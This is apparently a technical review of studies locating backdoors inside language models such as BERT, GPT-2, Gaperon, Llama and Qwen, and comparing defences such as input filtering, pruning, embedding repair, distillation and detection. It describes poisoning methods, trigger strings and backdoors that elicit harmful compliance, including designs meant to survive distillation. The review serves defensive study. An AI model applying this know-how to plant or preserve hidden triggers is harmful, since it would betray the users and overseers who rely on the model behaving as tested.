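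After fine-tuning each model on clean data, they put the trigger "cf" into a sentence about "a charming and often affecting journey". They then replaced it with "nm", a similar string that isn't a trigger, and measured the distance between the two versions after layer $i$:

$$d_i = \lVert h_i(\text{cf}) - h_i(\text{nm}) \rVert$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector of a given token after that layer. The vectors at the position of the swapped string naturally differ, so the classification token is more informative. In a BERT without a backdoor, its vector hardly depended on which string the sentence contained. With RIPPLES training, it differed clearly only in the upper layers, while with LWP it did so from the first layers on.

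The model, task and trigger were the same, so the difference very probably comes from the training method. The published comparison covers one example sentence and four of the twelve layers. It also shows the layer at which the signal reaches the classification token, which may be later than the layer whose weights first detect the trigger.

### Resetting the pooler

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove NeuBA, which also ties triggers to output vectors, by resetting parts of BERT to random values before fine-tuning. They tried the pooler, the last layer and both together. The pooler alone worked best, and these are the ASRs they report for it, in percent:

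| Task | Target label | No reset | Pooler reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | positive | 100.0 | 58.0 |
| | negative | 93.0 | 7.2 |
| Toxicity | toxic | 99.9 | 26.6 |
| | not toxic | 91.9 | 75.9 |
| Spam | spam | 99.2 | 26.7 |
| | not spam | 92.5 | 1.9 |

The reset lowered clean performance by at most half a point on any task. Zhang and colleagues infer that BERT stores this backdoor mainly in its top layers. They contrast BERT with VGGNet, an image model in which resetting the last layer had almost no effect.

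The pooler computes

$$p = \tanh(W_p\,C + b_p)$$

from the classification token's vector $C$, with 768 × 768 + 768 = 590,592 parameters, or about half a percent of the model. Suppose the trigger had already forced $C$ to a fixed vector before it reached the pooler. A new pooler would turn that fixed vector into another fixed vector, and the classifier would still give every triggered text the same label. It might be a different label from before, but the ASR for one of the two labels would stay near 100%. On the spam task, both fell below 27%.

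So the reset did more than reassign labels. Either the poisoned pooler contributed to the backdoor, for instance by making roughly similar vectors nearly identical, or a random pooler made fine-tuning change the layers below it more than usual. In the second case, the backdoor could have been in those lower layers all along. Freezing them after the reset would distinguish the two explanations, but Zhang and colleagues don't report such a test.

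The claim that the "top layers" hold the backdoor also goes beyond the evidence. Resetting the twelfth layer together with the pooler worked less well than resetting the pooler alone, which would be unexpected if the twelfth layer held much of the backdoor. The backdoor also often survived. An average of 58% over five runs could easily combine runs in which it still worked with runs in which it was gone.

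The inference doesn't apply to the other encoders. DistilBERT's developers removed the pooler. RoBERTa's developers dropped next-sentence prediction, the task that trains BERT's pooler, so ordinary RoBERTa pre-training doesn't train a pooler. An attacker could still train one and publish it with the model, but the user's software determines whether the classifier loads it. If the software puts a new random layer there instead, every user resets the pooler without knowing it.

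This could affect how to interpret NeuBA's results on RoBERTa, where its ASR was between 96.7% and 100%. If Zhang and colleagues' RoBERTa classifier started with a new layer in place of the pooler, the backdoor survived the reset that weakened it in BERT, so it must have been lower in the network. They don't say whether the classifier started this way, and BERT is the only language model on which they tested the reset. Comparing the names of the weights in a checkpoint with those in the finished classifier shows whether the pooler was replaced.

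### Ablation in small GPT-2 models

Lamparth and Reuel ran the most thorough tests on GPT-2-type decoders. They began with toy models of three layers and 338,000 parameters, then moved to GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters. They did not test the smallest GPT-2, which Lyu and colleagues included in their comparison.

The toy models learned from strings of words without grammar. Positive and negative words normally followed words of the same sentiment, but in 3% of the strings, negative words followed a positive trigger word such as "love". To measure the backdoor, Lamparth and Reuel gave the model a positive word followed by the trigger, and counted how many of its ten most likely next words were negative. The average share was 0.35 in a model with only positive and negative words, and 0.23 in one that also had neutral words.

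Their main test was mean ablation. It replaces the output of one module, such as a feed-forward block, with that module's average output over $N$ inputs without the trigger:

$$f(h) \;\rightarrow\; \bar f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(h_n)$$

An ablated module still produces a typical output, but it can no longer respond to the trigger. The table shows the share of negative words after ablating each module.

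| Model | Ablated module | No ablation | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of words | attention | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| | feed-forward | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Three kinds of words | attention | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| | feed-forward | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Ablating any feed-forward block stops the backdoor completely. Ablating attention in layer 1 also reduces the backdoor's measured effect to zero, but it makes the model incoherent, so this result isn't evidence about the backdoor in particular. Ablating attention in layer 2 strengthens the backdoor. In layer 3, it nearly removes the backdoor from one model and doubles its effect in the other. The layer 3 results fit poorly with the conclusion that only the feed-forward blocks drive the backdoor.

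A second method, the logit lens, treats a module's output as if it were the model's final output. In the model with three kinds of words, the first feed-forward block's output at the trigger pointed entirely to negative words, and the third block's output mostly did (0.75). The outputs of most attention heads pointed to positive words or to no particular kind.

Lamparth and Reuel also tried causal patching, which runs the model on a triggered input but replaces one module's output with its output from a harmless input. The negative words almost disappeared whichever module they patched, so they couldn't tell which modules were important. They suspect that the replacement outputs disrupted the model too much.

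Then they froze parts of the model while training it on the poisoned data. With all feed-forward blocks frozen, the backdoor took 50% longer to learn and produced a 60% lower share of negative words. The best backdoors appeared when only the embeddings and the first feed-forward block could change. From this, they concluded that the backdoor's signal passes through the attention heads, but the attack doesn't have to change their weights from the clean model.

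### Rebuilding the backdoor from a few directions

If the feed-forward blocks really hold the backdoor, a simple substitute for one of them should be able to restore it. Lamparth and Reuel recorded a block's outputs and found the directions $a_1, a_2, \dots$ along which they varied most. They then replaced the block with

$$f_{\text{PCP}}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\,(a_i\cdot h)\,a_i$$

This measures how far the incoming vector $h$ points along each of $r$ directions, and keeps only those components, scaled by the factors $\sigma_i$. In the toy model with two kinds of words, replacing the first block with a single direction left the share at 0.35. Multiplying that direction's factor by 0.6 removed the backdoor, and multiplying it by 1.1 raised the share to 0.42.

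Lamparth and Reuel had tuned the factors to reproduce the original scores, so the exact match is weaker evidence than it appears. Their control on the attention in layer 2 is better evidence. They replaced that attention in the same way, with four directions, and halving all four factors moved the share only from 0.23 to 0.30. Replacing the first block also damaged normal predictions, raising the model's loss from 5.46 to 6.25, but replacing the third did not raise it.

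### The same tests on GPT-2 Medium

For the larger model, Lamparth and Reuel fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on paragraphs from books. In 3% of them, they inserted a phrase such as "albert and james" and replaced a later sentence with a toxic one. Their ASR is the average probability of toxicity that a separate classifier assigns to the model's output. It was 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without, so this backdoor was weak too. Mean ablation gave these ASRs for the first eight layers:

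| Ablated module | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Feed-forward | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Ablating the first layer again broke the model's language, and ablating modules from layer 9 upwards had no significant effect. The remaining candidates for holding the backdoor are the feed-forward blocks in layers 2, 3, 4 and 6, all in the first quarter of the network.

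Ablating the blocks in layers 2 and 3 together gave 0.12, hardly less than ablating the one in layer 3 alone. If the two contributed separately, removing both should have lowered the value further. They may be successive steps in one chain, with the remaining 0.12 coming through a different path.

Replacing those two blocks with substitutes that had two directions each brought the ASR back up to 0.19 or down to 0.07, depending on the scaling factors. When Lamparth and Reuel put such substitutes into a clean GPT-2 Medium, the ASR was only 0.03. It rose to 0.06 when they also copied part of a swear word's embedding into the trigger's embeddings. The early blocks and the embeddings evidently contribute to the backdoor, but these simple versions of them are far from reproducing all of it.

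When a single feed-forward block stayed frozen during the poisoned fine-tuning, the ASR was 0.14 for layer 2 or 13, and 0.12 for layer 16 or 22. Yet ablation had found three of these four layers irrelevant. Lamparth and Reuel's explanation is that freezing a block changes what training can do, so the backdoor ends up elsewhere. If so, its location isn't a fixed property of GPT-2. It is still odd that the backdoor lost half its strength with 23 other blocks available. The paper doesn't report the variation between runs, so chance may play a part.

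The findings also apply only to backdoors that come from training on poisoned data, as Lamparth and Reuel point out. *BadEdit* (2024) plants a backdoor by model editing, which changes selected weights directly, so the attacker largely chooses where the backdoor is located.

### Where newer decoders carry the signal

Studies of current decoders have found backdoors near the start of the network, near the end and in between. Several of these studies use Gaperon, a family of French and English models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pre-training. A sequence of three Latin words makes these models continue an English text in French or German.

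*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* reports activation patching on Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The researchers ran each model on a text with a fake trigger $\tilde x$, which had as many tokens as the real one. They then gave one component $l$ its activation $a_l$ from a run with the real trigger $x$, and measured how much likelier the first French or German token $y$ became:

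$$\Delta_l = \log p\big(y \mid \tilde x,\; a_l(\tilde x) \leftarrow a_l(x)\big) - \log p(y \mid \tilde x)$$

The trigger's representation formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. Yet three heads that stood out for the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model are all in its last five layers. These results can both be right, because the model detects the trigger early and the late heads help determine the language of the output.

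*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces this path in the same model. According to the summary in *LLM Forensics*, early attention heads combine information from the trigger's tokens at the position of the last one. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that ordinary tests for language don't detect, and the last feed-forward block converts it into output that makes French words more likely.

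That last block accounts for about 62% of the measured causal effect, and attention in layer 17 for about 22%, with an uncertainty of 15 points. But switching off layer 17's attention output did not reduce the trigger's effect enough to confirm its role. So a component can carry a measurable share of the signal without being necessary.

In GPT-2 Medium the important feed-forward blocks were near the start, while in Gaperon the most important one is the last. Both models are decoders, so the direction of attention can't explain the difference. The payload might, because Gaperon could already write French and its last block may be where it always selects French words. The two studies also differ in model size, the stage of training at which the backdoor was introduced, and the test used.

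### Parts that detect the trigger and parts that control it

The experiments in *LLM Forensics* show that removing a component that responds to every triggered text and to nothing else often fails to remove the backdoor. The experiments used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vector into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. They covered three places in a middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon: the attention output, the feed-forward output, and the residual stream, which is the running vector to which every layer adds its results.

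All three places contained features that identified the French trigger almost perfectly. In texts without a trigger, adding the best feature from the residual stream made the model write French 89% of the time, compared with 2% for the best feature from the other two places. In one of the strongest runs, removing selected residual stream features cut French continuations of triggered texts from 82% to 3%.

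Removing the selected features after the last layer was too late to reduce the share of French, which rose from 71% to 77%.

Blocking a backdoor is also easier than triggering one. In one set of runs on German, removing residual features lowered the rate from 92% to zero, but adding a feature to normal text almost never produced German. The researchers attribute this to German making up less than 1% of the training data.

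The residual stream carries activations accumulated from earlier layers, not weights, so an intervention there can stop the backdoor's signal without showing which weights produced it. The intervention locates a point on the signal's path, but anyone who wanted to repair the weights would still have to find them.

### How little has to go

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, searched for the smallest part of a model whose removal disables the backdoor. They gave a switch to every neuron, meaning each single output of a weight matrix in attention or a feed-forward block, and trained the switches on 100 examples. The training rewarded normal answers to both clean and triggered inputs and penalised every neuron switched off.

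The tests covered three backdoors in each of two decoders. One made the model refuse requests after a Latin-sounding phrase, one made it comply with harmful requests after "cf", and one made it mislabel news items written in a poetic style.

| Model | Backdoor | Neurons removed | ASR before | ASR after | ASR after, on a different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | refusal | 0.42% | 100% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
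| | harmful answers | 0.13% | 90.6% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| | wrong labels | 0.14% | 100% | 15.2% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | refusal | 0.18% | 98.8% | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| | harmful answers | 0.13% | 85.6% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| | wrong labels | 0.08% | 100% | 10.9% | 6.6% |

Scores on three general benchmarks fell by at most 3.3 points, so the neurons contributed little to normal abilities. The style backdoor in Llama was the hardest to remove, perhaps because a style is spread across many tokens.

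The whole backdoor takes up more than 0.42% of the model, because disabling it only requires removing some of the neurons it needs. Yu and colleagues also looked for a set of neurons that could run the refusal backdoor by itself. It took about 1.7% of the neurons in Llama and 6.8% in Qwen, about 4 and 38 times as many as they had to remove to disable it.

There is also more than one place to disrupt the backdoor. In Llama, Yu and colleagues switched off whole attention heads instead of single neurons. Removing 37 of the 1,024 heads (3.61%) cut the refusal backdoor's ASR from 100% to 6.6% without changing any feed-forward blocks. Someone who ran only that test would conclude that the backdoor was in attention.

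The ASR can be misleading on its own. Without one of its optimisation steps, the search still reduced the ASR to zero, but it also destroyed the model, whose score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 72.5% to zero.

Some backdoors have no such compact weak point. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) describes an attack on models that reason in a series of internal vectors instead of words. Clean and triggered runs were almost identical in the first half of the network and diverged in the upper third. No single attention head had an effect above 0.03, compared with 0.90 in an earlier study of triggers in ordinary text. On one task, the researchers could read the right answer from each reasoning vector alone, but the model's final answer was always wrong because the backdoor lay in how the vectors combined.

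### Architecture or attack method

The table summarizes the main results. The last column lists where each test found an effect, which may not be where the attack changed the weights.

| Model | Attack | Test | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | EP | none needed | the trigger's embedding |
| BERT | POR and BadCSE | swap of embeddings and layers | transformer layers |
| BERT | RIPPLES training | triggered and harmless vectors, layer by layer | upper layers |
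| BERT | LWP | same | first layers onwards |
| BERT | NeuBA | reset before fine-tuning | pooler, possibly layers below it |
| GPT-2 Medium | data poisoning | mean ablation | feed-forward blocks in layers 2, 3, 4 and 6 |
| Gaperon 8B | poisoned pre-training data | activation patching | forms early, last feed-forward block produces the French |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B | data poisoning | trained switches | 0.08% to 0.42% of neurons |

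The backdoor's location varies more clearly with the attack method than with the architecture. The BERT rows all share one architecture, yet they place the backdoor in nearly every part of the model, from the embeddings to the pooler. The comparison of RIPPLES training and LWP is the strongest evidence because it also keeps the task, trigger and test the same.

The architecture may still affect where the backdoor is stored when the attacker doesn't choose the location and training determines it. The same poisoned data could create a backdoor in the early feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 but in higher layers of BERT, for instance because a GPT-2 classifier uses the last token and a BERT classifier uses the first. The table can't show whether this happens because its encoder and decoder rows differ in the attack and the test as well as the model, and the decoders mostly generate text while BERT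 classifies it.

None of these studies applies the same test to all four models, and none reports a test of where the backdoor is in RoBERTa or DistilBERT. A statement such as "BERT stores backdoors in its top layers and GPT-2 in its early feed-forward blocks" therefore compares two attacks, NeuBA and data poisoning, at least as much as it compares the two models.

A finer version of the component swap could fill the gap. For each model, an evaluator would fine-tune a clean copy and a poisoned copy from the same checkpoint, with the same starting classifier and the same order of examples. Moving one part $S$ at a time from the poisoned copy into the clean one gives the share of the backdoor that the part carries by itself:

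$$R(S) = \frac{\text{ASR}(\text{clean copy with poisoned } S) - \text{ASR}(\text{clean copy})}{\text{ASR}(\text{poisoned copy}) - \text{ASR}(\text{clean copy})}$$

Swapping clean parts into the poisoned copy would show which parts the backdoor needs. A twelve-layer model has 25 parts to swap, made up of the embeddings plus an attention block and a feed-forward block in each layer. Six-layer DistilBERT has 13. The classifier and any pooler would need their own swaps. Once both copies are trained, the swaps require no further training. A hybrid's attack success rate would be informative only if its clean accuracy stayed close to normal.

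## Removing a backdoor and what works on which model

Someone with a suspect model seldom knows the trigger and usually has no clean copy to take replacement parts from. They can still filter the inputs, fine-tune the model on clean data, prune it, repair its embeddings, or use it to train a new model. Each option assumes something about the backdoor and can fail if that assumption is wrong for the model.

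Das and colleagues compared six defences on several encoders. The table shows the remaining attack success rate (ASR) of a rare-word backdoor on SST-2, planted with dirty labels at a 10% poisoning rate. The scores are averages of five runs, and the last column gives the computing time on BERT.

| Defence | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | ALBERT | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAP (filter) | 0.002 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.043 | 28 |
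| X-GRAAD (filter) | 0.0 | 0.018 | 0.024 | 0.002 | 44 |
| ONION (filter) | 0.142 | 1.0 | 0.158 | 0.128 | 124 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.992 | 0.38 | 1,023 |
| MEFT (fine-tuning) | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.852 | 0.405 | 1,374 |
| PURE (head pruning) | 0.292 | 0.150 | 0.584 | 0.160 | 1,693 |

### Filtering the inputs

A filter works on the input text and leaves the weights alone, so it doesn't matter where in the model the backdoor is. It relies on the trigger standing out. ONION deletes words that make a sentence less probable under a language model. RAP adds a word chosen to disturb the prediction and flags texts whose prediction hardly changes. X-GRAAD uses attention and gradients to find the most suspicious token, then inserts or replaces a character or two in it, so "tq" might become "tqz".

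X-GRAAD garbles only texts whose score exceeds a threshold. For most models this is the 95th percentile of the scores on clean text, so about one clean text in 20 gets garbled too. ALBERT's threshold is the 65th percentile, so about one in three does. Clean accuracy on SST-2 usually falls by less than two points. But against LWS, an attack that learns which words to substitute, ALBERT's clean accuracy was only 0.815 with X-GRAAD, compared with 0.924 with ONION. The ASR with X-GRAAD was still 0.201.

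The ASR of zero for BERT is lower than even a perfect filter should reach, because such a filter would only bring the ASR down to the floor, which is about 9% for a rare word on SST-2. Das and colleagues may have left out texts that the model gets wrong anyway, or the garbling may favour the correct class. ONION's ASR of 0.142 is close to the highest floor that its clean accuracy allows (0.138), so the real difference between the two filters on BERT could be small.

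ONION's failure on RoBERTa on SST-2 is also suspicious. ONION filters the text before it reaches the classifier, and the same words are implausible whichever classifier is used. On IMDb and AG's News it cut the rare-word ASR on RoBERTa to 0.088 and 0.038, so a badly chosen setting on SST-2 seems a more likely cause than anything in RoBERTa. RAP's results are just as erratic. On IMDb it failed on BERT (0.963) and worked on DistilBERT (0.013), the reverse of its results on SST-2.

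Filters of this kind have little to detect when the trigger is a style or a sentence structure. In *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used ONION to clean poisoned SST-2 training data for BERT. The ASR fell from 100% to 21% for rare words and to 71% for a fixed sentence, but stayed at about 91% for a sentence structure. Das and colleagues tested X-GRAAD on inserted and substituted words, including phrases such as "a crimson echo", where it left an ASR of 0.058. Those results don't show how well it would work against a style trigger such as biblical prose.

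### Fine-tuning on clean data

Clean fine-tuning can remove a backdoor only if it changes the weights that the backdoor depends on. If the trigger never occurs in the clean data, the training doesn't penalise the model for responding to it. On BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, the rare-word backdoor was almost unchanged after clean fine-tuning.

Weight sharing might explain why ALBERT, at 0.38, looks like an exception. Its layers share their weights, so every update alters all of them at once, leaving no separate lower layer where a backdoor could remain unchanged. But if this were the reason, fine-tuning should also weaken other backdoors in ALBERT. The table gives the ASR after fine-tuning for DistilBERT first, then ALBERT.

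| Attack | SST-2 | IMDb | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.992 / 0.380 | 0.827 / 0.811 | 0.907 / 0.584 |
| RIPPLES | 1.000 / 0.998 | 0.827 / 0.813 | 0.985 / 0.927 |
| LWS | 1.000 / 0.989 | 0.827 / 0.809 | 0.984 / 0.479 |

ALBERT is clearly lower in three of the nine cases, and in the other six the gap is less than six points. Shared layers might make some backdoors easier to overwrite, but evidently not in general. An average of 0.38 over five runs could also include one or two runs in which the backdoor survived intact.

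The trigger can matter as much as the model. Das and colleagues used the same attack and dataset to plant different trigger phrases in BERT. Before fine-tuning, "a crimson echo" and "the silver quill" both had an ASR of 1.0. Afterwards, the ASR was 0.995 for "a crimson echo" and 0.040 for "the silver quill". Because the ASR can vary this much within one architecture, it is risky to attribute ALBERT's result to its architecture.

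The IMDb column probably overstates how well fine-tuning worked. All the encoders end up between 0.81 and 0.84 whatever the attack, and their clean accuracy is about four to six points lower than with the filters. Perhaps the fine-tuning code truncated long reviews, which would remove some triggers along with useful text. The backdoor may have survived completely.

Zhang and colleagues found that higher learning rates sharply reduced the ASR of NeuBA, the attack that ties triggers to fixed output vectors, but could also harm clean performance. MEFT first trains the model towards maximum uncertainty, so that the trigger loses its link to one label, and then fine-tunes it on clean data. On SST-2, MEFT left ALBERT's ASR between 0.289 and 0.405 for all three attacks, while BERT's stayed at 0.998 or above.

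For a rare-word backdoor in BERT on SST-2, Jin and colleagues report an ASR of 15.2% after MEFT, whereas Das and colleagues report 99.8%. Jin and colleagues note that MEFT needs more training on SST-2 than on AG's News, so training length could explain some of the difference. Because results can differ this much, a defence's score as a baseline in someone else's paper is weak evidence of how well the defence works.

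For these four models, a user with enough clean data to fine-tune is often better off downloading the original checkpoint from a trusted source and fine-tuning that, which takes about as much work as repairing the suspect model. Repair makes sense mainly when someone else trained the suspect model on data that the user doesn't have.

### Pruning neurons and heads

Fine-pruning assumes that the backdoor uses neurons that are idle on ordinary text. The defender runs clean inputs through the model, removes a share of the least active neurons and fine-tunes what is left. Zhang and colleagues applied it to the outputs of BERT's attention and feed-forward blocks. They compared it with neural attention distillation (NAD), in which a second network guides the suspect model's attention during fine-tuning. These are the ASRs for NeuBA, in percent:

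| Task | Target label | No defence | NAD | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | positive | 100.0 | 100.0 | 8.7 |
| | negative | 93.0 | 99.7 | 12.5 |
| Toxicity | toxic | 99.9 | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| | not toxic | 91.9 | 62.6 | 44.6 |
| Spam | spam | 99.2 | 100.0 | 2.1 |
| | not spam | 92.5 | 98.6 | 2.0 |

Fine-pruning lowered clean performance by at most 1.2 points and did better than resetting the pooler on four of the six labels. The 44.6% for "not toxic" may be mostly ordinary errors, since a weak attack on an unpoisoned BERT reached 30.4% for that label.

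However, the experiment gave the defender an unrealistic advantage. Zhang and colleagues tried pruning between 10% and 60% of the idle neurons and picked the share for each dataset partly by how well it resisted NeuBA. A defender who doesn't know the triggers can't choose this way and could only prune until clean accuracy began to drop, which might not be enough to remove the backdoor.

PURE instead prunes attention heads in which the classification token's attention varies little across clean texts, then evens out the attention in the remaining heads and fine-tunes the model. This approach assumes that the backdoor works through heads that contribute little to the model's normal task.

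PURE works most consistently on ALBERT. Across three attacks and three datasets, the ASR after PURE never exceeds 0.174 on ALBERT, and on AG's News it is at most 0.026. On DistilBERT it ranges from 0.183 to 0.985. ALBERT's shared layers are a more convincing explanation here than they were for fine-tuning, because deleting a head from its single attention block deletes it from every layer. Such a deletion should also harm normal predictions more. The IMDb results are consistent with this, since PURE's clean accuracy is about four points below that of plain fine-tuning on ALBERT, about one point below it on BERT, and less than that on DistilBERT. However, no experiment has isolated the cause.

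PURE left RoBERTa with a rare-word attack success rate of 0.150 on SST-2, which consists of film reviews, but 0.992 on AG's News. Testing on SST-2 alone would have greatly overstated how well PURE works.

Jin and colleagues retrain suspicious heads instead of deleting them. On a rare-word backdoor in BERT, retraining alone lowered clean accuracy by nine points. Adding fine-tuning with a lower learning rate for suspicious heads reduced that loss to 1.6 points and brought the ASR down to 11.2%. On a sentence-structure backdoor, the full method left an ASR of 15.7%, compared with 35.3% for PURE. Jin and colleagues attribute PURE's weaker result to such triggers spreading attention over many tokens.

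The same defences were also tested on Llama2-7B, a decoder. Fine-pruning and PURE left a higher attack success rate (ASR) on it than on BERT in all ten combinations of attack and task. This doesn't show that decoders are harder to clean, because ordinary errors can also count as successful attacks. After PURE, Llama2's clean accuracy on sentiment was only about 80%, so ordinary errors could give up to 40% of one class the attacker's label.

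The best way to choose which attention heads to prune also seems to depend on the trigger, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which strategy to use. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) compared six strategies that need neither the trigger nor a clean model. Selecting heads by their gradients worked best against triggers based on sentence structure, while strategies based on reinforcement learning and Bayesian uncertainty worked better against triggers based on style.

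### Repairing the embeddings

If the attacker changed only one embedding row, as in embedding poisoning, replacing that row removes the backdoor. Backdoor Token Unlearning (BTU) extends this idea to backdoors from poisoned data. It works during training, so the user needs the poisoned dataset and not just the finished model.

BTU detects triggers by how quickly their embeddings change. A trigger predicts the target label far more reliably than an ordinary word does, so its row moves faster than most when only the embedding table can change. Jiang and colleagues measure this movement in three rounds and flag the rows that move furthest in each. They first train the table with the rest of the model frozen, then repeat this with the transformer layers removed, and finally repeat it without the tokens already flagged.

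Then they repair each flagged row one component at a time:

$$e^{c}_i = \begin{cases} e'_i & \text{if } |e'_i - e_i| < \bar d \\ p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $e_i$ and $e'_i$ are component $i$ before and after training, $\bar d$ is the average distance that rows moved, and $p_i$ is component $i$ of the padding token's embedding. Components that hardly changed keep their values, which preserves some of the word's normal meaning. A short round of fine-tuning on clean data follows.

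The table shows the ASR on BERT before and after BTU, in percent, at a poisoning rate of 10%.

| Trigger | Sentiment | Toxicity | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100.0 → 6.0 | 100.0 → 4.0 | 100.0 → 0.8 |
| Fixed sentence | 100.0 → 5.5 | 100.0 → 5.2 | 100.0 → 1.6 |
| Style | 54.7 → 6.8 | 52.3 → 5.3 | 73.7 → 11.5 |
| Syntax | 90.5 → 24.4 | 97.6 → 12.8 | 100.0 → 37.4 |

Jiang and colleagues explain that changing embeddings weakens a style or syntax backdoor because the rewritten sentences often contain the same conjunctions, such as "when" and "if", and the model partly relies on those words. At a poisoning rate of 0.7%, BTU cut the ASR of a fixed sentence from 92.4% to 7.4%, while the best of the other six defences in that test reduced it to 38.3%.

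In a control experiment for BTU, replacing the flagged embedding rows with the original rows from pre-training left the fixed-sentence attack with a 99.9% success rate. Using the padding token's row instead reduced the rate to 4.9%. Restoring the original rows would have removed the backdoor if it were in the embeddings, so the later layers must have learned to respond to the trigger's original embedding. BTU works by keeping that embedding from reaching them.

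Jiang and colleagues also tried BTU on three other models, using SST-2 and two triggers:

| Trigger | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 5.5 | 19.7 | 25.8 | 5.2 |
| Syntax | 24.4 | 23.6 | 30.0 | 22.1 |

The paper gives no ASRs without the defence for the last three models, so the table doesn't show how much BTU lowered them. With the fixed-sentence trigger, the ASRs on RoBERTa and GPT-2 are above about 12% and 19%, the highest that ordinary errors could produce given each model's clean accuracy, which suggests that some of the backdoor remained. GPT-2 has no padding token unless the user assigns one, and the choice of token could affect the repair.

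### Distilling into a new model

Another option, which takes more compute, is to train a new student model on the answers of the suspect model, the teacher. The backdoor should affect the teacher's answers only when the trigger is present, so a student trained on clean text should not learn it. This method does not depend on where the backdoor is in the teacher.

Distillation does not pass on a backdoor when the trigger is simple and the distillation text is carefully chosen. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma teachers to refuse any request containing "tq", then distilled them into smaller models of the same families. They measured selectivity, the refusal rate with "tq" minus the average rate with six similar strings such as "zx". When none of the 3,000 distillation prompts contained the trigger, the students' selectivity was within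 0.004 of zero in every family.

When 150 of the prompts (5%) contained the trigger, the outcome depended on the trigger's position. The table shows how often each model refused prompts containing "tq", followed by its refusal rate for the other strings.

| Family | Position of "tq" | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | random | 0.96 / 0.51 | 0.16 / 0.19 |
| | end | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.44 |
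| Llama | random | 1.00 / 0.38 | 0.47 / 0.28 |
| | end | 1.00 / 0.71 | 0.97 / 0.06 |
| Gemma | random | 1.00 / 0.14 | 0.79 / 0.26 |
| | end | 1.00 / 0.13 | 0.97 / 0.17 |

When the trigger was at the end of the prompt, the backdoor always passed to the student, but the teacher wasn't always the cause. Sumit and colleagues trained more students on the same prompts, with human-written answers and the planted refusals. For triggers at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher. Qwen's student, the smallest at 0.5 billion parameters, did not. A user who checks the teacher but not the distillation data could therefore still end up with a backdoored model.

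A backdoored student can also look clean if the test puts the trigger in the wrong place. Gemma teachers trained with "tq" at the end of requests still refused 44% to 89% of requests with "tq" in the middle. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of requests with "tq" in the middle, but 85% to 88% of requests with "tq" at the end.

An attacker who expects a model to be distilled can design a backdoor that passes to the student. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) describes a trigger made of several tokens that are each common in ordinary text. The full combination rarely occurs in the distillation data, but the separate tokens influence the teacher's output probabilities enough to pass on the backdoor. Training the student only on the teacher's written answers would hide those probabilities, though teachers can also pass on biases through text.

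None of these experiments distilled a poisoned BERT into a DistilBERT. The usual DistilBERT recipe copies the student's initial weights from the teacher, so a backdoor could be copied with them. When distilling to remove a backdoor, it is safer to initialize the student from a trusted checkpoint.

### GPT-2 and other decoders

Kim and colleagues tested defences on both BERT and GPT-2 Medium, but only for federated learning. Capping the size of updates or adding noise to the combined model did little to stop the attacks. Even with noise added, ordinary rare-word poisoning and RIPPLES both reached an ASR of 100% on BERT almost immediately, and rare-word attacks on GPT-2 reached 90% within 17 rounds.

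Screening assumes that a malicious update looks different from honest ones. Multi-Krum, one of the two screening methods, gives each participant $i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

where $V_i$ is the participant's update and $N_i$ contains the updates nearest to it. The server averages only the updates with the lowest scores. This stopped rare-word attacks on both models but not the offensive-sentence trigger, which Kim and colleagues tried only on GPT-2. Screening took 27 seconds per round for GPT-2 Medium with Multi-Krum and 63 with FLAME, the other method, compared with 3.9 for the simpler defences. Someone who receives only the finished model has no separate updates to screen.

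They could at least find out whether it is likely to contain a backdoor. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CLIBE*, present a detector for triggers such as styles and sentence structures, which scans for rare words would miss. CLIBE assumes that a backdoored model is only a small change of weights away from always giving the target label. It slightly alters the query, key and value matrices of one attention layer until the model mislabels up to 80 ordinary texts as the target class. Then it checks whether other texts get the same label with similar confidence. It sorts their confidence margins into intervals and computes the entropy

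$$H = -\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\log\frac{n_i}{N}$$

where $n_i$ of the $N$ margins fall in interval $i$. If the margins cluster tightly, $H$ is low, and a value below 2.0 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

In the main tests, CLIBE detected 75% to 100% of backdoored BERT models and 80% to 100% of backdoored RoBERTa models, depending on the task and trigger. It wrongly flagged at most 10% of clean models. It also detected at least 19 of 20 BERT models in which attackers had confined the backdoor to layers below the one CLIBE alters, so it doesn't need to alter the layer that holds the backdoor.

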